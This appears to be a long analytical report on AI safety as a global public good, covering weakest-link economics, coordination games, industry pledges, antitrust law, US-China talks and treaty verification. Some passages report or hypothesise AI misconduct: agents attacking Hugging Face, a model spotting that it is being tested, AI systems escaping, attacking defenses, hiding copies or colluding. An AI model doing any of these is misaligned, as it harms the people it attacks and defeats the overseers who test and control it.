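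One advantage of weakest-link goods is that no party can leave its share to others, because nobody else can supply it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free-riding would be lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, and their experiments supported this. When a weakest-link good fails, the cause is less likely to be free-riding than that some party can't do its share, doesn't care enough or doubts that the others will do theirs.

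### How the world got rid of smallpox

Suppose a patient infects *R*₀ other people when nobody is immune. If a country vaccinates a fraction *p* of its people, each patient infects only (1 − *p*)*R*₀, and the disease dies out once that number falls below 1. For polio, with an *R*₀ of about 6, the country has to vaccinate about 83% of its people. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, calls eradication a weakest-link game because even the least-vaccinated country has to reach the threshold. Botswana, for example, got rid of smallpox, but the disease then came back from South Africa.

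The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and promised 25 million doses of vaccine. WHO adopted the plan the next year but spent only about $500,000 a year on it in the early 1960s, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. The United States promised more support in 1965, so both Cold War rivals were backing the same campaign. WHO's members then approved, by two votes, a $2.4 million budget for an intensified program, or about $50,000 for each country that needed a program. Somalia recorded the last naturally occurring case in October 1977.

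The countries that still had smallpox spent about $200 million on eradicating it from 1967 to 1979, and international donors spent $98 million. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* cites D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, as saying that most of the affected countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease. The United States had spent $92.8 million on smallpox vaccinations at home in 1968 alone, and eradication now saves it the total of its contributions every 26 days. Even so, all the donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years.

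Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, estimates that the worldwide benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the cost, but concludes that the campaign "very nearly failed". Eradication required every country to eliminate the disease, and some could not do so without help. Any rich country could have paid for that help. According to Barrett, as summarized in Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, they held back because each expected another to pay and no strong lobby was pressing for eradication.

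A country that can eliminate a disease may still choose not to. Suppose elimination would cost the last infected country 50 but save it only 30, while saving everyone else 200. That country won't eliminate the disease unless the others pay or pressure it to.

Smallpox was an easy case in one important respect, because the countries least able to eliminate it gained nothing from the virus and mostly needed money, vaccine and trained staff. A careless AI developer may already be rich and may profit from what others want it to stop doing.

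### Sorting the parts of AI safety

AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the future of AI, applied Barrett's wider classification of public goods to superintelligence. That classification includes mutual restraint, where countries supply a good by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. AI Impacts treats the technical problem of making superintelligence safe as a best-shot good, like asteroid defense. It expects that if governments were not racing, some would seriously try to solve this problem out of self-interest. Governments would also have to refrain from seizing the benefits of superintelligence for their own countries, which AI Impacts classes as a separate problem of mutual restraint. Fear that a rival would seize those benefits could start a race.

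Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, agree that a technical breakthrough would be a best-shot good. They class shared standards for assessing AI as a sum, which needs broad participation so that developers don't move to countries with looser rules. They put basic safety measures and monitoring, wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, in a weakest-link category. AI Impacts puts no part of the problem in that category, while Blomquist and colleagues leave out mutual restraint. The difference matters because people who see a careless party as a weak link will want to help it, while those who think it lacks restraint will want to deter it.

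Neither scheme has a place for declining to build a dangerous system at all. This choice fits Barrett's idea of mutual restraint, and puts the parts of AI safety roughly as follows:

| Part of AI safety | Closest kind of good |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Sum if results accumulate, best-shot if one breakthrough is enough |
| Applying the research | Weakest-link |
| Containing dangerous systems | Weakest-link |
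| Not building them | Mutual restraint |

Mutual restraint resembles a weakest-link good when one builder is enough to cause a disaster. But in Barrett's classification, restraint needs no financing and is hard to enforce, whereas money can sometimes repair a weak link. AI Impacts takes some hope from the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No country has used them in war since 1945, although several have had military reasons to.

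Sharing safety research with a careless developer can also backfire. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work makes AI more capable. For instance, better tools for understanding what happens inside a model could help a developer both supervise that model and build a more powerful one. Plans for responding to accidents carry less of this risk, so they would be better to share first.

### Ten careful developers

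Suppose each of ten developers has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster, and a disaster at any one of them would harm everyone. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten avoid disaster is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty developers, it is about 36%. For ten developers to reach 95% together, each would need about a 99.5% chance of avoiding disaster.

This differs slightly from a pure weakest-link problem, because every developer's risk counts, not only the largest. But the world's chance of avoiding a disaster still can't be higher than the least careful developer's chance of not causing one. If nine developers were perfectly safe and the tenth had an even chance of causing a disaster, the world's chance of avoiding one would be 50%, and the other nine couldn't raise it by doing more at their own laboratories.

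The developers' chances are probably not independent, since they use similar methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and may overlook the same flaw. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a flaw that would cause a disaster at every developer, and each has enough separate risk to leave its own total at 5%. The chance that everyone avoids disaster is then much higher than under independence:

| Sources of risk | 10 developers | 20 developers |
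|---|---|---|
| All separate | 60% | 36% |
| Partly shared | 79% | 64% |
| All shared | 95% | 95% |

Correlation helps here because it concentrates the failures in the same cases. It hurts if the world can survive one failure as long as other developers' systems still work. The chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion with separate risks, but 3% with the partly shared risks. So copying one developer's methods makes a first disaster less likely but may leave nobody able to contain it.

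### The most optimistic developer

Even if all developers want what is best for the world, they may disagree about whether a system is safe to release. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when several well-meaning parties can each act alone on their own judgment, someone will act more often than is best. The party most likely to act is the one that has underestimated the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

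Suppose releasing a model would do 10 units of harm, and each developer estimates the release's value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also 10 units. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release would do good. With five developers, the chance that at least one reaches this conclusion is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. None of the developers is greedy and all are equally careful, so a different one might make the mistake next time.

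Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage parties from acting alone in such cases. If five developers released the model only when at least three thought it beneficial, the chance of release would fall from 58% to 3%. The developers would have to share their estimates honestly, but a company that expects to profit from a release has a reason to exaggerate its benefits.

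The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action often turns out well, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. The release of the coronavirus genome supports this objection, since Zhang and Holmes published it while Chinese officials were withholding their own results. The case for conformity is stronger when nobody can undo the action, as when a developer publishes a model and cannot recall the copies.

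### When everyone would rather be careful

A weakest-link good can fail even when nobody is reckless and all the parties know exactly what is at stake. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had people choose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Higher effort cost more, and everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, describes the results and uses a version with these payoffs:

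payoff = $0.20 + $0.20 × (lowest choice) − $0.10 × (own choice)

Each player earns $0.90 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.30 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 loses $0.30 if anyone else chooses 1. This is a stag hunt with seven levels, and nobody can gain by choosing a lower number than the rest of the group.

In van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Weber combines these results with those of similar experiments, as they stood in the fifth round:

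| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The earlier arithmetic helps explain why group size matters so much. In a large group, slight doubts about each person are enough to make everyone choose 1. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better than choosing 1 only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. A player who is 95% sure that each person will choose 7 should also choose 7 when there is one partner. With 14 others, the chance that they all choose 7 is only 49%, so the player should choose 1.

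Weber found that large groups can do better if they start small and grow slowly. All five of his groups that began with 12 people fell to the lowest level. He then started other groups with two people and added newcomers a few at a time. When the newcomers had seen how the group behaved before they joined, several groups stayed above the lowest level when they reached 12, and some stayed at the highest. When the newcomers had not seen this, every group fell to the lowest level.

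These players risked only cents and, unlike AI companies, could not talk or sign contracts. Weber notes that large groups find it hard to coordinate even when they can talk, but that changing the incentives has helped groups of seven or eight in a few experiments. A few developers that publicly kept to a strict standard might therefore have a better chance of bringing in others than a large conference that tried to start with everyone. This would help with developers that want to be careful but distrust the rest, though it would do little about one that earns more by being careless.

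With a legal standard of care, developers could also know what to expect of each other. For weakest-link systems, Varian recommends making a party pay for a failure only if it took less care than the law required. But a company that caused a worldwide catastrophe could not pay for the damage, and there might be no court left to hold it liable, so any penalty would have to come before the catastrophe.

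### How many developers count?

Only a few companies can train frontier AI, which is reassuring if the danger comes from the most capable systems. But other developers catch up, and some publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to eight months.

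The gap may have changed since then. Companies also hold some models back before release, so open-weight models probably lag further behind the best existing systems than behind the best released ones. But if a gap of several months persists, only a few companies will have a dangerous ability for roughly that long. Suppose five companies have it at first, each with a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that they all avoid it is 77%. If fifty more groups then start using an open-weight model with the same ability and are equally careful, the chance falls to about 6%, assuming independence. Groups that use the same model would share many of its flaws, so the real figure should be higher. But some of them may remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can switch off all the copies.

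### Could the best defender protect everyone?

People who worry less about careless developers can reply that the rest of the world will have AI too. If a careful company's systems could find and stop every dangerous one, safety would become a best-shot good, meaning that it would depend on the most effective single effort. A large country might pay for such a defense alone, just to protect its own people. Blomquist and colleagues discuss the possibility of a few powerful states supplying AI safety this way, but add that uncoordinated action by great powers could encourage a race.

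Safety depends heavily on the relative cost of attack and defense. In Varian's model, each unit of attack cancels a unit of defense. Suppose defense costs 2 a unit and the defender values safety at 1,000, while attack costs 1 a unit and the attacker values success at 100. Each unit then costs the defender 0.2% of what it has at stake and the attacker 1%. The attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to deter it. If cheaper computing cuts the cost of attack to 0.1 a unit, the attacker's cost falls to 0.1% of its stake, and it keeps fighting even if the defender makes the greatest effort it can.

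The risk also depends on whether a failed attack has consequences for the AI. Suppose a defense stops 99% of attempts. An AI that could try 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if half of all failed attempts led defenders to find the AI and shut it down for good, its chance of ever succeeding would be about 2%, however many times it was willing to try. Good detection can therefore make up for an imperfect defense, unless the AI can hide copies of itself.

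The defense must also reach everyone in time. A company can write a software patch for the whole world, but a hospital that never installs it is still vulnerable. If an attacker can do enough damage through that hospital, protection becomes a weakest-link good again. Physical defenses take longer. Britain began vaccinating against COVID-19 about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which is longer than either estimate of the open-weight lag. If a company discovered that its AI could help people design a dangerous virus, it might not have time to prepare a vaccine before others had the same ability.

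Finally, the defender's own AI has to be trustworthy. If all the leading systems share a flaw, the strongest one may be no use against the others and could even join them. Even a trustworthy system that could stop every dangerous AI might also let its owner disable a rival's weapons or industry. Other states would have good reason to fear that owner, and they might race to build such a defense first unless they had some say over its use.

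## What have rival companies and governments agreed on AI so far?

AI companies and governments have made many promises about dangerous AI since 2023. By early December 2026, none had set a binding limit on how fast rivals could make their systems more capable, though some had changed what companies did. A promise is worth more if outsiders can check it, if keeping it requires a sacrifice, and if competitors then do the same.

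### Pledges with a way out

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before releasing them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit. But each company was to choose its own limit and judge for itself whether a model had reached it.

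Anthropic had made a similar pledge in 2023, saying it would pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

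Each condition makes sense for the company that sets it, because a company that stops alone loses customers, investors and researchers while its rivals remain as dangerous as before. But if every company will stop only when the others do, they can all carry on without breaking a promise. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls this a pledge "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse.

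Conditional promises can work in a stag hunt, but only if a company can verify that its rivals have stopped. In early 2026, companies had no reliable way to do that.

### From a staff statement to a White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

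The signatories did not promise to slow anything down, so signing required little sacrifice and there was no commitment to verify. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He hoped to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone would know it and know that the others knew it. This can provide some of the trust that a stag hunt requires. The statement also counts against Karnofsky's view that too many developers don't want to slow down, although most employees have little say over their company's pace.

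On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace himself. He was worried by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
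3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right but did not make the same promise. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said companies could hold back new capabilities from the public but that research was unlikely to slow.

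The promise about evaluators is the clearest case so far of one company leading a rival to take the same step. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his own account. OpenAI also had another reason to welcome outside evaluators, since its agents had carried out the July attack.

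Evaluators who could see inside several companies would provide much of what conditional promises lack. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms can keep to a slower pace for longer if each can see the other's internal progress. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. He says full access is expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning company, because it has trade secrets to protect.

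On September 29 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight: controls on each company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing.

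The accord has more signatories than the September promises but commits them to less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Its four layers of controls concern how companies supervise their models, and a company could satisfy all of them while developing AI as fast as before. Companies also still police themselves, because the board committee is responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any danger an auditor finds.

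An earlier release shows that outside testing may achieve little when the company makes the final decision. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether its model Astra was safe. Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time. OpenAI had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, which was expensive, to improve security and do more testing, but it released Astra anyway.

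### The proposals of November 30

By November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for rules that would bind their competitors. In his second essay, Amodei rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves itself and, according to Mynavi News' report on the delay (2026), let regulators hold back models whose safeguards did not match their abilities.

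Amodei argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also acted on its own. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay.

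Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so people have time to study each model before it helps build the next.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how quickly each generation follows the last. If all work on the next generation stops during the wait, the time between generations grows by these proportions:

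| Time between generations without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days | 6% | 25% | 38% |
| 120 days | 12% | 50% | 75% |
| 30 days | 47% | 200% | 300% |

A fixed wait would therefore slow companies most when AI was speeding up research most, which is when people would need the time. Companies could keep working with their older models, which would reduce the effect. They would also have an incentive to describe capabilities research as safety research, so someone would need to check what the research was for.

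Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. But in a share prospectus filed on October 26, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The filing shows that the company had decided on a delay at least a month before Amodei presented it as an example to others.

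The delay is probably a real sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article from Freedom Bunker. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic had released new models on September 22 and November 9, so it still had recent products to sell during the delay. It had also postponed the general release of some newer models until it could better detect misuse.

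Freedom Bunker cites Google's launch of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 as evidence that Google was not slowing down. But the launches came before Amodei's announcement, so they don't show how Google responded to it.

OpenAI responded the same day with a proposal rather than a matching delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold.

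They suggest using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities a model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and divide it into words or fragments in the same way. Later training can make a model better at hacking or research without improving its perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss dangerous abilities.

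OpenAI decided to publish its models' perplexity over time even though competitors could learn from it. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and says it had no way of knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. This is the trust problem of a stag hunt, in which cooperating benefits each party only if the others cooperate too. Amodei wants to limit how fast AI develops, and OpenAI wants to limit the level it reaches, but both want rules that would impose the same burdens on their competitors.

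Mowshowitz is skeptical that the new proposals would restrain an unwilling company. He supports Amodei's call for risk reports but thinks companies could easily game them. The major companies already test their models and let outsiders do so, so requiring tests would change little unless somebody could act on the results. Axios also judged in December that more had been said than done. That criticism is fair about binding limits, but delaying a training run and publishing performance figures are concrete actions.

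### What competitors may agree by law

Amodei writes in his first essay that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat deals between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal, whatever their purpose.

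Safety is a weak defense for agreements that limit competition. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price because it feared that doing so would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that justification in 1978, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

Two cases against carmakers are closer parallels to an agreement to slow AI. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would be holding back something dangerous rather than something useful, but they would still be agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and they could not be sure that a court would accept the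 difference.

Rivals can still do a good deal together:

- Each may slow down by its own decision and say publicly why.
- They may share safety research and set technical standards, if they do not use these to shut out competitors or divide the market.
- They may lobby together for a law that would restrict them all.
- They may follow such a law once it exists, since obeying it is not a conspiracy.

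The government can also approve a voluntary agreement in advance. The Defense Production Act gives companies some protection from competition law when they join an agreement the president has authorized for national defense. The US government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Without such approval, Altman and Amodei can publish similar proposals on the same day, but privately agreeing to delay their next training runs until March would be a serious legal risk.

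### Would regulation mostly protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", regulatory capture being when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the danger. But a sincere company can still propose rules that suit it, and Amodei published his second essay 11 days after Anthropic began trading on the stock market.

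Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video startup, makes a similar objection in Freedom Bunker's article. He argues that leading companies can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules. He also says that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

A rule can favor the leading companies or their smaller competitors, depending on which it burdens more. If audits and risk reports cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. A waiting period would give smaller competitors time to catch up, because only a company whose new model was a large advance would have to wait.

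Other parts of Amodei's proposal also count against the charge. Passages quoted by Mowshowitz show that Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. Both would expose Anthropic to more legal risk. The objection about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator strong enough to stop a dangerous project could also stop a harmless one for political reasons.

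### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round that year.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed a danger they shared, but it probably required neither government to give up much, since neither is known to have planned to give that decision to a machine. It is also hard to check because command systems are secret, and its wording would allow an officer to always approve what the software recommended.

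The United States has done more to restrict China's AI development than to agree with it on common limits. In October 2022 it began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, agreed to similar restrictions on equipment in 2023. This shows that competing suppliers can act together when their governments require it, even if they lose sales.

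The US has often changed its chip controls as American companies redesigned chips to stay within the limits and smugglers evaded them. In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell a less powerful chip, the H20, to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share. China has used its own leverage by tightening controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. It suspended some of these controls after Trump and Xi met in October 2025.

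Amodei sees chip controls as part of slowing down safely. He argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept its pace, delaying each generation of American models by a full 90 days would use up a six-month lead after two generations and a twelve-month lead after four.

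This is the strongest reason to doubt that democracies can slow down alone. But the calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep moving just as fast without newer American models to learn from. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would advance the frontier much after catching up. He also criticizes Amodei for not saying whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined.

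Chinese state media see the combination of slower development and chip controls as an attempt to keep China behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Even if the controls preserve an American lead, they give China a reason to develop AI faster and to distrust offers of cooperation.

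Trump did not want a slowdown either, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In his public remarks, Xi put more emphasis on keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents and to hold the next exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither side promised to restrict its own AI.

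The channel could still help in an emergency. If an AI escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the US government could warn Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But each government would have to admit embarrassing failures, and the other would have to answer and believe it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

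A statement from Shenzhen in November 2026 addressed human involvement in military decisions, a wider subject than the nuclear launches discussed in Lima. New chip restrictions came the same week. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let each country inspect the other's missile sites, but promises about human judgment are much harder to verify.

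## What would make an agreement between rivals hold?

Inspections help only if a country expects to lose by breaking its promise. No court can force a great power to keep a treaty, so each member must have its own reason to stay. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements in which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

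### Why large agreements shrink

Barrett works through a case in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. If *Q* is the total amount they clean up and *q* is one country's own share of the work, that country's payoff is

10*Q* − *q*²/8

A country acting alone cleans up 40 units, because any further unit would cost it more than the benefit of 10 it gets back. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to the other members, so each country in an agreement of *k* members cleans up 40*k* units.

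| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the agreement has two members, a third country loses nothing by joining, since it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 if it joined and 6,200 if it didn't, so it stays out. An agreement that started with all ten countries wouldn't hold, because a country that left would get 32,600 instead of 20,000. The agreement settles at three members and achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

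Barrett tried other versions of the model and found that many countries sign only when the agreement achieves little more than they would have done anyway. When cooperation would gain a lot, only a few countries can sustain it. In a large group, one departure barely hurts the others, so they have little reason to reduce their own cooperation much in response, and a country that quits expects only a mild punishment. The others could threaten to stop cooperating forever, but according to the FAO report, nobody would believe them because everyone would then want to renegotiate. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that the limit depends on the problem, since three countries can be too many in some cases and 200 can be few enough in others.

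A state would gain less from free-riding on an AI pause than on a pollution agreement, which would help the pause hold. A country that stops cleaning up still benefits from its neighbors' efforts, but a state that left the pause to race would endanger itself and would probably end the pause. It might, however, gain far more from getting ahead.

### Changing the payoffs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits its success partly to two measures that made joining worthwhile. Members agreed to ban trade with non-members in the chemicals and in products containing them. Rich members also helped poorer ones pay to comply, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

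A trade ban could hold Barrett's ten-country agreement together. If an outsider loses 1,500 in trade for every member, staying out of a three-member agreement is worth 1,700 and joining is worth 5,600. With nine members, staying out is worth 19,100 and joining is worth 20,000, so all ten countries join. The penalty for staying out grows with each new member, which offsets the temptation to free-ride that would otherwise break up the agreement.

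Members must be willing to carry out a trade ban even though they lose trade too. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was credible because banning trade would have stopped production from moving to non-members. By 2008 nobody had needed to carry it out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a much weaker penalty. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, but it could demand a generous new limit first or miss the target again.

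The Montreal Protocol also benefited from luck. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals that caused it was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the substitutes. An AI company has no comparable substitute to sell if a treaty forbids its next model.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the trade ban would be selling advanced chips only to members. Access to the best permitted models, or a share of the income from them, could serve as the payment. But a threat to withhold chips works only on a country that would otherwise get them. If the United States denies China its best chips whatever China does, it has less to offer in return for restraint.

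### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons. It provides for no routine inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it expanded its weapons program under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments.

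Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their sites in 1991. Because the treaty had no inspections, it could not expose the country that cheated, and the country that complied had no way to prove it. AI research poses a similar difficulty because the same work can serve a permitted product or a forbidden one, much as a vaccine laboratory can also grow pathogens for weapons.

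### What could inspectors check?

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examine five families of possible AI agreements and find workable ways to verify some of them, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the project began, says an ideal inspection would prove compliance without revealing either side's most important secrets.

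What inspectors can check depends largely on how much physical equipment an activity needs:

| Activity | How easily could a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Making and owning advanced chips | Fairly easily, through factory records and counts of chips |
| Running large data centers | Fairly easily, since they take up space and use a lot of electricity |
| Large training runs | Possibly, with access to the data center |
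| Small training runs | With great difficulty |
| Inventing better algorithms | With great difficulty, since an idea needs no building |
| Stealing a model | With great difficulty, since the owner still has the original |

A developer could let inspectors check a training run by saving a sealed record of each stage. The inspectors would pick some stages at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results with the record. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stages, checking 60 random stages would catch at least one false one about 95% of the time. But this only covers runs on chips the inspectors know about, so they would also need a reliable count of chips.

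*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. A cheating government would have to get past all six layers. Much of this technology has not been built or thoroughly tested, and Baker thinks it needs significant further research before governments could rely on it.

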